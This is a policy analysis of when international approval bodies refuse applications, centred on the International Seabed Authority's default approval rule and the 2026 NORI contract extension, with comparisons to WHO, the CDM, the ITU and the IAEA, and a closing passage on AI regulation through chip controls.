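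Another source of dependence would be cheap to remove. The ISA has a voluntary fund that helps members from developing countries attend meetings of the Commission and the Finance Committee. In June 2026 it was overdrawn by $115,418. In 2025 the Assembly encouraged contractors, among others, to donate to the ISA's voluntary trust funds, so companies could help pay for their reviewers' travel. Covering the overdraft from the main budget would take less than 0.5 per cent of the money planned for 2027–2028.

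## Voting rules and the political cost of refusing a state

The Council would have very little power to reject the Commission's recommendations even if the Commission had its own data and no ties to applicants. Once the Commission recommends an application, the support of two of the Council's 36 governments can be enough to approve it. Governments also have reason not to use the little power they have, because refusing a contractor means refusing its sponsoring state.

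### The default approval rule at the seabed authority

The rule dates from 1994, when governments revised the seabed part of the Convention on the Law of the Sea to meet objections from developed countries. The *Agreement relating to the implementation of part XI* (1994) requires the Council to approve a plan of work that the Commission has recommended unless the Council votes to disapprove it. Disapproval takes two-thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority of those present and voting in each of four groups, known as chambers.

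Three of the chambers have only four members each. One consists of large consumers or importers of the metals found on the seabed, one of countries that have invested heavily in seabed mining, and one of major exporters that mine the same metals on land. The fourth contains the developing countries among the other 24 members.

If all four members of a small chamber vote, a majority is three, so two votes for the applicant defeat a refusal in that chamber and therefore in the whole Council. The application would still pass even if the other 34 governments all voted to refuse it. Abstentions help the applicant further, because a member that abstains does not count as voting under the Council's rules of procedure (International Seabed Authority, 2022).

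| Members of a four-seat chamber who vote | Votes needed there to refuse | Votes that save the application |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If two members abstain and the other two split, there is no majority for refusal, and a single government has saved the application.

If an application has only 12 supporters, the other 24 members make up exactly two-thirds of the Council and could refuse it, unless some chamber contains enough supporters to stop them. With 13 supporters, the application is safe wherever they sit.

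The Council can refuse a plan much more easily when the Commission recommends disapproval or makes no recommendation. It may still approve the plan, but only under its ordinary rules, which require a two-thirds majority and no majority against in any chamber. If all 36 members vote, the applicant needs at least 24 supporters. A favourable recommendation can reduce that number to two. The Commission decides by a simple majority when it votes, so 21 of its 41 members and two governments could in principle secure approval for a plan that everyone else opposed.

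The Council must also decide within a set period, normally 60 days, or the plan counts as approved. The period is longer only if the Council decides to extend it. The Council met in July 2026 and was not due to meet again until March 2027, so a recommended plan left for the next session would have been approved by default. The deadline did not affect India's crusts application or the Bahrain-sponsored one, because both stalled in the Commission before the 60 days had begun.

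For some early applicants, the treaty removed even this limited power to refuse. Companies and governments registered as "pioneer investors" before the ISA existed had 36 months from the Convention's entry into force to request approval, and their plans were then "considered to be approved". Some other applicants that had started work early automatically passed the financial and technical tests if their sponsoring state certified that they had spent at least $30 million on research and exploration. Some of the ISA's approvals therefore don't show how its members judge an application.

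The treaty contains a similar provision for commercial mining. A government whose company intends to apply can ask the Council to finish the mining rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the application under the treaty's general principles. This wording leaves unclear whether the Council could refuse such an application after considering it.

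There is a reasonable case for making refusal difficult. Under the Council's ordinary voting rules, three members of the exporters' chamber could block any application, and those countries might lose money if seabed mining lowered metal prices. The default approval rule stops them from shutting out a competitor that has met the technical requirements. But it also leaves judgements such as what counts as "effective protection" of the ocean almost entirely to the Commission. The Commission's members can see themselves as only advisers while the Council treats their advice as binding, so nobody feels responsible for the decision.

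Under a rule like this, a record without refusals is weak evidence of the applicants' quality. The Council could be unable to stop several poor plans in a row if the Commission had recommended each one.

### The Metals Company applies to the United States

An outside option is what a refused applicant can still do without the body's approval. For seabed miners, the main one is an American licence. The United States has not ratified the Convention, and its 1980 law allows the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license mining in international waters. The legality of these licences under international law is disputed.

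Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) is a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, and is sponsored by Nauru, which the ISA now calls Naoero. In March 2025, towards the end of a Council meeting, The Metals Company announced that another subsidiary, TMC USA, would apply to mine commercially under American law. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the ISA's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, replied that unilateral mining would violate international law.

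In April, President Trump ordered federal agencies to make seabed mining easier, including in international waters, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). TMC USA then applied to NOAA for rights to many of the areas that the group's ISA contracts already covered, Mongabay reported.

The Council responded on 21 July 2025 by opening an inquiry into contractors at risk of breaking their contracts, without naming any company. It told the Commission to pay specific attention to "direct or indirect actions" that might conflict with the international system. In January 2026 the Secretary-General wrote to all 21 contractors, and by mid-February all had replied that nothing had put them at risk of non-compliance. NORI added that the Council's decision was unlawful.

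*Case concerning an inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), an order of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, sets out the replies. The Commission was not satisfied with them and questioned two contractors further. It asked NORI whether it had done or planned anything that might help someone appropriate part of the seabed outside the Convention, and whether it had acted inconsistently with its exclusive rights. It also asked whether this included sharing its exploration data with anyone outside the contract. The answers were due by 31 May.

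In April, NORI asked the Commission to explain its procedure and the legal basis of the questions instead of answering them directly. The chair replied in May that the Commission was not in session and that she could not speak for it on her own. NORI then declared a dispute and signed an application to the tribunal dated 30 May, the day before its answers were due. The tribunal received it on 5 June. Tonga Offshore Mining, a sister company, brought a parallel case.

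These were the first lawsuits between opposing parties to reach the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber. NORI asked the judges to suspend the inquiry and to stop the ISA from using it against the company's pending application for a five-year extension. It added that the order should not prevent the Commission from recommending approval.

### The tribunal's orders of 18 July

The lawsuit affected the extension before the judges made any ruling. On 29 June the Chamber's president asked both sides to avoid steps that might hinder a later order. The ISA's lawyers found the request so broad that they advised the Commission to suspend work on extending NORI's contract, which was due to expire on 22 July.

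On 7 July the ISA told the tribunal that the Commission would go ahead after all. It gave three reasons: NORI wanted the extension, a recommendation would not be final, and letting the contract expire was "likely to result in a dispute". The Commission recommended the extension three days later.

On 18 July, the Chamber unanimously declined to suspend the inquiry but found a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to NORI's right to a fair procedure, according to ITLOS's press release *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026). It ordered the ISA to observe due process in both the inquiry and the extension, and to explain its questions well enough for the company to answer them. It also ordered both sides to avoid making the dispute worse.

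The judges did not decide whether NORI had broken its contract or whether the ISA had treated it unfairly. They accepted that the Convention bars them from judging how the ISA uses its discretion, so they considered only procedure. Hong (2026), in *Before Exploitation Begins*, read the orders as adding safeguards for contractors while preserving the ISA's power to supervise them.

Both sides could find some support in the Seabed Disputes Chamber's orders. The Metals Company (2026) welcomed them and argued that governments and companies had invested in the expectation of predictable rules. The International Seabed Authority stressed in its *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* that the judges had not prejudged the merits.

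### The extension of 20 July

Two days after the orders, the Council extended NORI's contract to July 2031. The 1994 Agreement entitles a contractor to an extension if it made "efforts in good faith" to follow its plan of work but could not finish preparing for mining for reasons beyond its control, or if "prevailing economic circumstances do not justify proceeding to the exploitation stage".

The test is narrow and does not cover whether an affiliate has applied to another regulator or whether the contractor's parent company respects the ISA's authority. Read literally, the second ground does not even require good faith, so a contractor that had behaved badly could still claim an extension if metal prices were too low to justify mining.

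According to the Commission's report to the Council, published by the International Seabed Authority (ISA), NORI argued that reasons beyond its control had held it back and that economic circumstances did not justify moving on to mining. At the same time, TMC USA was asking the American government for permission to mine many of the same areas. That request could be consistent with NORI's economic argument if the obstacle was the ISA's lack of mining rules, since investors may be unwilling to pay for a mine with no known royalty rate. In its conclusion, the Commission found that NORI had made good-faith efforts and accepted its first argument, but did not mention the second.

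In the Council, many governments wanted to keep the extension separate from the inquiry. Brazil said that approval was not a judgment on whether contractors had complied, and Mexico argued that separating the two gave more legal certainty. France, Germany, Spain, Monaco, Greece, Ireland and Switzerland wanted it to be clear that approval would not limit what the ISA could do if the inquiry found a breach. The African Group said that the extension did not settle the matters under inquiry, and that the inquiry did not prove that anyone had broken the rules.

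Deciding the extension separately from the inquiry had a practical advantage. A refusal based on an unfinished inquiry would have punished NORI before it had a proper chance to answer, which was what the company had complained of to the tribunal. The ISA had also given the judges a formal undertaking that the extension was "entirely separate" from the inquiry, so combining the two when the Council met would have broken that undertaking.

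Costa Rica and Chile did not accept a complete separation. They argued that the ISA should consider a contractor's record, including whether it had acted in good faith, when extending or granting contracts. The treaty gives this view some support, since good faith is part of the first ground.

Greenpeace questioned whether NORI met that condition. It told the Council that data collected under the ISA contract had directly informed TMC USA's applications to the American regulator. In its own statement, Greenpeace also cited a sponsorship agreement between Nauru and NORI, revised in May 2025, as a sign that the company had prepared for unlawful mining. It noted that the tribunal had not ordered the ISA to grant an extension. Louisa Casson of Greenpeace International called the decision a "dangerous precedent", according to Mongabay.

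The critics are right that the Council had a legal argument for refusing. But to use it, the Council would have had to reject the Commission's finding of good faith with no finding of its own from the inquiry. It could have asked for a shorter extension, since five years is only the treaty's maximum. A one-year extension would have kept the contract in force while the Commission finished its questions. Instead, the next scheduled decision on the contract is in 2031. If the inquiry finds a breach before then, the ISA will have to act against a contract in force, which takes more resolve than letting one expire.

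### The inquiry, the lawsuits and the permits since July

The inquiry is moving slowly. On 24 July the Council gave the Commission until the end of the second part of the ISA's 2027 session to explain its questions or supply the information that the contractors wanted. NORI was supposed to answer those questions in May 2026, so the delay could exceed a year even before the Commission considers the answers. The judges also still have to decide the lawsuits, though both sides had to report to the tribunal by 31 August on how they were carrying out the orders.

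The American process has moved faster. At the July session the United States stressed that it had only announced receiving applications and had not approved any. NOAA has since certified TMC USA's application for an exploration licence, a preliminary step. On 30 September two conservation groups sued over the certification, arguing that NOAA had not released the relevant documents for public review, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

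On 9 November the company announced that it expected NOAA to decide on both the exploration licence and the commercial mining permit by mid-December. Its shares rose 13 per cent that morning, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026), which suggests that investors value the American route highly.

Other companies are also applying outside the ISA. Schuler (2026) reported in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* that Deep Sea Minerals Corp.'s exploration application had passed an early check. The applications made outside the ISA overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of seabed that the ISA has reserved for its future mining arm and for developing countries.

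### Legal criteria, litigation and the outside option

The Council extended NORI's contract after the company threatened to leave. On the same day, it extended the German and Chinese contracts in decisions identical in form, although their holders were not suing the ISA. Every known applicant for an extension has received one. This suggests that the legal test was enough to produce the NORI decision without the threat, a lawsuit or an American permit.

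The two-thirds rule probably did not decide the matter either. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account of the debate mentions no vote, and the rule covers approval of a plan of work but does not mention extensions. If the rule does apply to extensions, a government that wanted to refuse one would have known it had almost no chance of winning. That may have discouraged members from calling a vote, but the debate gives no direct evidence of this.

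Litigation affected the procedure more clearly than the result. It first led the ISA to suspend the extension application, then gave the ISA a reason to hurry, because letting the contract expire would have risked another dispute. The undertaking to the tribunal also made it harder for the Council to refuse the application on the basis of the inquiry.

Refusal is also more likely than approval to lead to a lawsuit, so an official who wants to avoid court will usually find approval safer. A refused contractor has money at stake and can go to the Chamber, and the 1994 Agreement expressly sends disputes over disapproved plans to the Convention's dispute procedures. Campaign groups that oppose an approval have no such right. A government that belongs to the Convention could bring a case against an approval, but it would have to oppose another member over harm that falls mostly on the ocean and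 on humanity in general.

Judging the effect of the outside option requires estimating what a refusal would have achieved. Suppose a project would do 80 units of damage under an international body's supervision and 100 units without it. If refusal stops the project with probability p, the expected damage after a refusal is 100 × (1 − p), so refusing reduces the damage only if p is above 20 per cent. If refusal also leads to lawsuits and lost cooperation that are as bad for the body as 30 units of damage, p must be above 50 per cent. A better outside option for the applicant lowers p and so weakens the case for refusing.

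However, this calculation considers only one project. Greenpeace warned the Council that if the ISA imposed no consequences, companies could take this as permission to go outside it. Suppose approval makes a second unsupervised project, also worth 100 units of damage, 40 percentage points more likely. Approval then causes 120 units of expected damage in total, and refusal is better whenever p is above 10 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show that the outside option can be an argument for refusal as well as against it, depending on how many other applicants are watching the decision.

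NORI's behaviour suggests that the American route is an imperfect substitute for an ISA contract. It went to court partly to protect its extension, even though its sister company was already applying to NOAA. An ISA contract gives exclusive rights that the Convention's members recognise, whereas a company with only an American permit may have trouble with partners and buyers in those countries. TMC USA depends on Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch company, for its technology, and Greenpeace's Dutch branch has commissioned a legal opinion that such work is unlawful.

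Mining under an American permit would not free the United States from all international duties either. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argued that the duties to prevent pollution and to assess environmental effects in advance are customary law, so they also bind countries outside the Convention. Sediment clouds from mining would drift beyond any licensed area. On this view, a state takes on more responsibility by licensing alone, although it is unclear who could make the United States honour it.

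The ISA therefore had some leverage, because it could withhold something NORI wanted. It could have used this leverage by requiring contractors and their affiliates to choose between the two systems, but it would have needed such a rule before the extension came up. In July, the Council had only the existing test, which covers the contractor's efforts but not its other options.

A refusal would also have been a defeat for Nauru, a small island state. According to PINA, the Pacific Islands news service, Nauru's ambassador told the Council that protecting his country's role as a sponsoring state was a priority. Council members who wanted to refuse would have had to disappoint him in person, for a benefit spread across more than 170 members. Governments with their own contractors had another reason for caution, because if doubts about compliance blocked an extension, the precedent might later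 be used against them. Nobody gave this reason in the debate, so it is only a plausible motive.

### World Heritage listings and World Bank loans

If the International Seabed Authority's unusual voting rule were the main reason for its lack of refusals, bodies with ordinary rules should refuse more readily. The World Heritage Committee, whose 21 member governments decide which sites join UNESCO's World Heritage List, requires two-thirds of those voting to approve a site, rather than to refuse one. Before the vote, two expert organisations, ICOMOS for cultural sites and IUCN for natural ones, advise the Committee to list the site, send it back for more work or reject it.

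The Committee has repeatedly listed sites against expert advice. In 2012 it listed the Church of the Nativity in Bethlehem as an emergency case, although ICOMOS had advised against using the emergency procedure. The vote was 13 to 6, with two abstentions, and 13 was the minimum for the required two-thirds of votes cast. Palestine had joined UNESCO the year before, so the vote was also about its standing as a state. The example is extreme, but it shows governments gathering enough votes to override experts when the politics mattered enough to them.

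Listing a site that the experts wanted to reject is a more serious override than listing one they wanted to send back, because it overrules them on the site's value and not just on whether the application is ready. A site they wanted to send back may well deserve its place. Any measure of how political the Committee is should count these cases separately. It should also include withdrawals, because a government normally can't nominate a rejected site again and so has good reason to withdraw when the experts recommend rejection.

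At the World Bank, a simple majority can reject a loan. The executive directors vote on behalf of member governments, and their votes are weighted largely by shareholding, so a few rich countries have a large say. The board still very rarely votes a loan down. Staff negotiate each loan with the borrowing government before the board sees it, and managers have little reason to present one they expect to fail.

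In 2000 China withdrew a request for World Bank money to resettle poor farmers on land in Qinghai province that Tibetans regarded as theirs. An independent panel had found that the Bank broke its own policies in preparing the project, and major shareholders would not approve it on terms that China accepted. China announced that it would pay for the resettlement itself, so the directors could keep the Bank out of the project but could not stop it.

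These cases suggest that repealing the ISA's default approval rule would make refusals possible but not common. The governments on the Council would still need one another's votes, and most weak applications would probably still be corrected or withdrawn before a vote. The change would matter most for a plan that the Commission had recommended but a clear majority of governments opposed, since under the present rule two votes in some chambers are enough to block its rejection.

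## When international bodies do refuse

Some international bodies refuse applications often, so refusal is possible even when many governments decide together. Over two decades, a WHO committee turned down 41 per cent of applications to add new medicines to its list of essential medicines. A United Nations board for carbon credits approved fewer than half of the calculation methods it decided on. In most of these cases, though, the refused applicant could carry on with what it was doing.

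### Essential medicines

WHO's Model List of Essential Medicines guides governments on which medicines a health system most needs, and agencies such as UNICEF use it to decide what to buy first. Every two years WHO invites applications from companies, universities, medical societies and individuals. An independent expert committee reviews the evidence on each medicine's public health value, efficacy, safety and cost-effectiveness, then advises WHO's Director-General. The committee assesses the medicine itself, whereas prequalification assesses a particular manufacturer's version of it.

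*Medicines not recommended for inclusion in the WHO essential medicines list* (Costa, Del Grosso et al., 2025) covers applications to add new medicines from 2002 to 2023. The WHO committee turned down 148 of the 359 applications, or 41.2 per cent. The rate for individual medicines was probably higher, because an application covering several medicines counted as a success if the committee accepted any of them. The refusal rate for applications ranged from about 25 per cent in 2002, 2007 and 2015 to 69 per cent in 2005. Some of this variation may be chance, because each round had only about 30 applications on average.

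The committee's most common objection, in 92 of the 148 cases, was that the clinical evidence was weak, immature or incomplete. It raised economic objections in 49 cases and safety concerns in 40, and it often gave more than one reason. It never refused a medicine only because the price was high.

After adjusting for other differences, Costa and colleagues found that applications from companies had four times the odds of refusal of those from the baseline group. If the baseline group had a 30 per cent chance of refusal, for example, a company would have a 63 per cent chance. This fits the theory of self-selection, since applying is cheap and a place on the list can open up a worldwide market. Applicants can also reapply after a refusal, and the committee has repeatedly turned down long-acting insulins and a combination pill for preventing heart disease.

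Medicines with "orphan" status, which regulators grant mainly to treatments for rare diseases, had about 75% lower odds of refusal than other medicines. Costa and colleagues suggested, as one explanation, that applicants put forward only the orphan medicines that met WHO's criteria.

The committee's 41 per cent refusal rate is good evidence that it applies a real standard, but not that it is stricter than bodies with lower rates. Refusing is easier for the committee than for the ISA's Council, because turning down a medicine seldom means turning down a government.

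### Carbon credits

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a scheme under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, gave credits to projects that cut emissions in developing countries. Industrialised countries could count the credits towards their own targets. A project qualified only if it was "additional", meaning that it cut emissions below what they would have been without the scheme. An executive board of ten members and ten alternates decided which projects to register. It also approved the methodologies, the rules for testing whether a type of project was additional and calculating how much it cut emissions. Gehring (2009) compared the board's autonomy to that of an independent regulatory agency.

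*What determines UN approval of greenhouse gas emission reduction projects* (Flues, Michaelowa and Michaelowa, 2009) analyses the board's decisions up to October 2007. Its figures combine rejections with withdrawals, so they are not formal refusal rates.

| | Methodologies | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 107 | 824 |
| Rejected or withdrawn | 131 | 51 |
| Share rejected or withdrawn | 55% | 5.8% |

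Over the same years, the same board was far harder on methodologies than on projects. One reason is that projects were screened before they reached the board. Each had to use an approved methodology and be validated by an outside auditor before it could request registration. Another is that the board had to approve a methodology, but it registered a project automatically unless some of its members or a government involved asked for a review. The 5.8 per cent also leaves out some of the board's objections to projects, because another 100 were under review or facing requests for review or correction when the data ended.

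The board's decisions on methodologies matched its expert panel's final recommendations in 215 of 218 cases. They differed from the panel's first assessments in 26 cases, and the board was stricter in 19 of those.

Board membership also seems to have helped. For a methodology of average quality, having the host country on the board raised the estimated chance of approval by 22.6 percentage points. If an international organisation, usually the World Bank, had developed the methodology, the chance rose by 32.8 points. For projects, membership mattered more clearly for the country buying the credits than for the host country, and a seat on the board added at most about 5 points to an already high chance.

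These estimates are less certain than they look. The effect on methodologies appears when the researchers control for the panel's first assessment, but not when they control for its final one. A board member chaired the panel, and Flues and colleagues argued that lobbying had influenced its final assessments. They also found no advantage for countries in the years before or after they had a seat, which makes it less likely that those countries produced better methodologies. But a government might learn what the board wanted while it had a member there, which would produce the same pattern without favouritism. One of the three researchers scored the quality of every project application himself, and he also served on the team that assessed projects for the board.

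The board registered all 29 projects whose credits the World Bank was buying. With an overall success rate of 94 per cent, that would happen by chance about 18 per cent of the time, so it is not strong evidence of favouritism.

Flues and colleagues found that the board became stricter over time on both methodologies and projects. They had expected this because a new scheme first needs some approved projects to show that it works, and later needs some rejections to be credible. The trend seems to have continued as criticism grew. Murray reported in *CDM crackdown continues as board rejects fresh Chinese wind projects* that the board had approved 32 Chinese wind farms and rejected six, or 16 per cent, as it tried to bolster confidence in the scheme. This rejection rate is nearly three times the earlier rate for projects, but it covers a single batch of one project type.

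The board was less willing to act against applicants already in the queue. In July 2011 it decided to revise a disputed methodology for coal power plants but did not suspend it immediately, according to Carbon Market Watch's *CDM Executive Board dismisses advice to suspend carbon offsetting coal projects* (2011). The 32 projects then in validation could still apply under the old rules. The group warned that this gave developers a reason to hurry, and complained that board members had conflicts of interest.

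### Satellite deadlines

A government normally has seven years from its filing to bring a satellite's frequencies into use. If it misses the deadline, the ITU cancels its rights to those frequencies, and the government loses its priority over later filings. The deadline stops governments from holding orbital positions for "paper satellites" that nobody builds.

The Radio Regulations Board, a panel of twelve, can extend the deadline on only two grounds. One is that another satellite due to share the same rocket is late. The other is force majeure, for which the Board's report to the 2023 world radiocommunication conference, published by ITU, lists four conditions:

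- The event was beyond the operator's control and not self-induced.
- Nobody foresaw it, or it was inevitable.
- It made meeting the deadline impossible, not just harder.
- It actually caused the operator to miss the deadline.

The government has to prove all four conditions, and any other request has to wait for the world conference. During the COVID-19 pandemic the Board accepted that the first two were met, but some requests still failed because the satellite would have been late anyway. Forrester (2022) reported in *ITU toughens up on late satellites* that the Board refused Luxembourg more time for its planned Cleosat constellation in March 2022. The Board was gentler with Papua New Guinea, which had applied on behalf of the operator Intelsat, and invited it to submit a new request.

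At its March 2026 meeting the Board took up nine requests for extensions. ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026) give the outcomes:

| Outcome | Requests | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | 5 | Japan, South Korea (two), Iran (two) |
| Held over for more information | 2 | Spain, Oman |
| Found not to be force majeure | 1 | Italy |
| Not considered, because the rights had already been cancelled | 1 | United Kingdom |

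If only Italy's case counts as a refusal, the formal refusal rate is 1 in 6, or 17 per cent. The non-approval share is 4 in 9, or 44 per cent. One meeting is a small sample, but the Board granted both of Iran's requests and turned down Italy's, so it doesn't seem to have favoured the politically better-connected governments.

The Board's reasoning was also consistent from case to case. Italy had tried to hold its frequencies with a small stand-in satellite, but the vehicle carrying it towards its final orbit failed. The vehicle had never flown in space before, and the Board held that the operator had known and accepted the risk. The Board had already refused the United Kingdom an extension for two other satellite networks over the failure of the same vehicle. Japan's satellite was lost in a failed launch, but the Board accepted that failure as force majeure and gave Japan until September.

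The Board refused Australia's request a few months after Italy's. Australia had asked for two more years to bring the Optus-11 satellite into service because component problems had delayed delivery by about four years. According to ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026), the Board refused because the operator had chosen a complex design on a new platform and had accepted the risks. Australia's first deadline is not until May 2027, so it still has some time to find another satellite.

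When the rules are unclear, the Board is more lenient. China had to have its CENTISPACE-2 system in use at an altitude of 975 kilometres by 11 September 2025. The first satellite's propulsion had failed, and ten replacements did not get close enough to the right altitude until January 2026. The rules did not specify how close this type of system had to be. The Board decided that China had met the deadline and recorded 11 September as the date. One member said leniency was appropriate because there was no relevant rule.

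Refusals at the ITU also benefit identifiable parties, unlike a refusal to let someone mine the seabed. Papua New Guinea, which has rights to a nearby orbital position, wrote to ask the Board to attach conditions to any extension for Oman. The Board does not grant conditional extensions, but letters like this remind its members that leniency towards one government can harm another.

### The Arak reactor

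The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives its members technical help with peaceful nuclear projects. In November 2006, its members considered 832 requests for help, according to the Associated Press' *IAEA board agrees to deny Iran any help with reactor*. One was Iran's request for help with a heavy-water reactor at Arak. Such reactors are well suited to producing plutonium, which can be used in bombs.

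The agency had long approved such requests routinely, as Mail & Guardian's *UN poised to freeze Iran atom aid* (2006) noted, and developing countries feared a precedent for denying them nuclear technology. The board of governors nevertheless left Arak out of the programme it approved. It accepted seven other Iranian projects that it judged harmless, according to Dawn's *IAEA blocks aid for Iran's reactor* (2006). It therefore refused about 0.1 per cent of all requests, but one in eight of the Iranian requests that these reports mention.

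Governments reached the decision by consensus, partly because they did not have to agree on what it meant. The American ambassador insisted that the board had removed the project, not deferred it (Schulte 2006, *Statement by U.S. Ambassador Gregory Schulte on Removing Arak*). A diplomat from a developing country said of the request, "It certainly is not denied", because Iran could ask again (News On 6, *IAEA board agrees to deny Iranian request for help in building reactor*). Both readings had some merit because the approved programme covered only two years.

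The need for consensus strengthened the opponents' position. Several members said they could not approve Iran's other projects if the Arak reactor was included. Bolivia warned that a vote would endanger the whole aid package, according to an American diplomatic cable published by Scoop. Each developing country that wanted help with its own projects therefore had a reason to accept leaving the reactor out.

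The Arms Control Association pointed out in *Security Council Deadlocks on Iran* that Iran was already building the reactor. Iran's delegation had said that the country would continue with or without the agency's help, and it did. The refusal only kept the agency's money and expertise out of the project.

### Methyl bromide and Iraqi imports

Two other systems made refusals easier to agree on by dividing them into small pieces. The Montreal Protocol phased out methyl bromide, a fumigant that damages the ozone layer, but let governments ask for exemptions for critical uses, such as treating the soil for particular crops. Each government requested a number of tonnes, a technical committee assessed whether farmers had workable alternatives, and the treaty's members decided how much to allow.

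The members could approve a request but grant less than the government had asked for. A government that got most of its tonnage had little reason to fight over the rest, and members could reduce the amount again the next year as alternatives improved. A count of rejected requests would miss most of these partial refusals, because they were cuts to requests that the members approved. The gap between the amounts requested and granted is an imperfect measure of strictness, because governments could inflate their requests.

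The Iraq sanctions committee, in contrast, made it very easy for a single government to refuse. The committee, which had the same members as the United Nations Security Council, reviewed contracts for goods that Iraq wanted to buy with its oil revenue under the oil-for-food programme. It worked by consensus, so any member could put a contract on hold, and the United States did so most often. Many holds were on equipment that might also have had military uses.

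A hold was formally a deferral, since the committee could release the contract once the objecting member was satisfied. But holding a contract for months had much the same effect as refusing it, and a member could do so without persuading anyone else. The number of holds therefore largely reflects how cautious one or two governments were, and is a poor guide to what the committee as a whole would have refused.

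### Six features compared

The table compares the six cases. Approval counts as easy to block if the applicant gets nothing without the decision-makers' agreement. For the CDM, the table covers methodologies because the board refused those most often.

| Case | Clear criteria | Many applications | Small stakes per case | Partial refusal possible | Easy to block | Refusal stops the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
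| Essential medicines | Mostly | Yes | Yes, for governments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carbon methodologies | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes, through revision | Yes | No |
| Satellite deadlines | Yes | Several per meeting | Mixed | Yes, a shorter extension | Yes | No |
| Methyl bromide | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Yes, fewer tonnes | Fairly | Yes, if governments enforce it |
| Iraqi imports | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes, contract by contract | Yes, for any member | Mostly |
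| Arak reactor | No | Yes | No | Yes, project by project | Yes | No |

Partial refusal and ease of blocking are the most consistent features of the six bodies. All six could refuse part of a request, and in all six an applicant without enough support got less than it asked for, or nothing. The ISA's rule is the reverse, because it approves applications by default.

Bodies that refuse applications also often receive many of them, which probably makes refusal less awkward, because a committee that turns down a dozen medicines in one round is not singling anyone out. In the IAEA case, however, members singled out one project among hundreds.

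Only four of the cases had clear criteria, but these seem to have changed the kind of refusal bodies could give. The Radio Regulations Board could tell Australia that its case did not meet the definition of force majeure without commenting on Australia's good faith. Where criteria were weak, as with Iraq and Arak, refusal depended on powerful governments caring enough to object. The stakes varied widely, so bodies can refuse even when the stakes are high, though doing so probably requires more determined opponents.

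None of this proves that these features cause refusals, because this section covers only cases that ended in refusal. Suppose that nine in ten international approval bodies can refuse part of an application. Six bodies picked at random would then all have this power about 53 per cent of the time, even if it had no effect on how often they refuse. To learn whether a feature matters, researchers also need to know how common it is among bodies that almost never refuse. At the World Bank, for example, a loan needs a positive vote, yet the directors hardly ever reject one.

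Comparisons within one body are more convincing, because the members and the politics stay much the same. The CDM board rejected methodologies, which needed its active approval, far more often than projects, which did not. The Radio Regulations Board refused Australia under a clear rule and was lenient towards China when it had no clear rule to apply. Both comparisons suggest that the rules themselves affect how often a body refuses, but neither isolates their effect. Expert assessments were public for methodologies but confidential for projects, and China's satellites had at least reached the right orbit by the time the Board decided.

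A better study would choose the bodies, for example every United Nations body that approves applications in a given year, before counting their refusals, withdrawals and deferrals.

### Refusing approval and stopping an activity

An approval body that refuses an application can withhold only the benefits it grants. WHO's committee can keep a medicine off its list, but the manufacturer can still sell it, and governments can still add it to their national lists. The Radio Regulations Board can refuse to extend protection for a satellite's frequencies, but the operator can still launch the satellite and seek new rights, with lower priority than governments that filed earlier.

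The CDM is unusual because a project that its board correctly refused would often go ahead without its approval. A wind farm profitable enough to be built without credits was not additional, and the board was supposed to reject it so that the developer could not sell credits for emissions cuts that would have happened anyway. The number of rejected wind farms that were built would therefore be a poor measure of whether the board's refusals worked.

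Even a direct request to stop can fail. Iran has complained to the ITU since 2023 about Starlink, a satellite internet service that operates on its territory without its permission. The ITU's Radio Regulations Board has repeatedly called for the operator to disable the terminals, and in March 2026 its members agreed to press Norway and the United States, which had notified the ITU of the system. The service was still available in Iran. One member said the Board had used all its tools and had no mandate to enforce its decisions. Another said it had no authority to suspend the system's frequencies, which Iran wanted it to do.

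The Iraq committee came closest to enforcing its refusals, because the United Nations controlled the account that held Iraq's oil revenue. A supplier whose contract was on hold could not be paid from that account, although Iraq could still smuggle goods. National governments enforced decisions on methyl bromide exemptions in a similar way, by controlling how much methyl bromide companies could produce and import. The IAEA had no such control over Arak, because Iran had its own money, engineers and building site.

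## What power to refuse AI proposals include and how attempts to restrain developers have gone

Several proposals for regulating frontier AI would give a refusal more force than the IAEA's refusal over the Arak reactor had, because they would control computer chips. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make, so a developer that can't get the chips can't easily ignore a refusal. No international body has this power today. The best-known attempts to restrain developers in 2026 came from the US government, which issued one binding order and otherwise relied mostly on requests.

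### Three proposals compared

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes dividing the power to refuse between national regulators and an international agency. Companies would deal with the regulator in their own country. At first they would only have to report a large training run, but later they would need approval before starting one. A developer would have to argue in detail that the run was acceptably safe, much as the operator of a nuclear power plant does. The regulator would decide again before release, using independent tests. If a model did poorly, the regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Many weak applications would therefore probably be corrected rather than refused, as they are at the European Medicines Agency.

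The international agency would certify countries whose regulation met common standards, and a country without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Belfield pointed out that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on only one to three companies, whereas each good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Refusing chips should therefore be more effective than refusing nuclear equipment. But chips already delivered would keep working, and a country that could make its own would lose much less.

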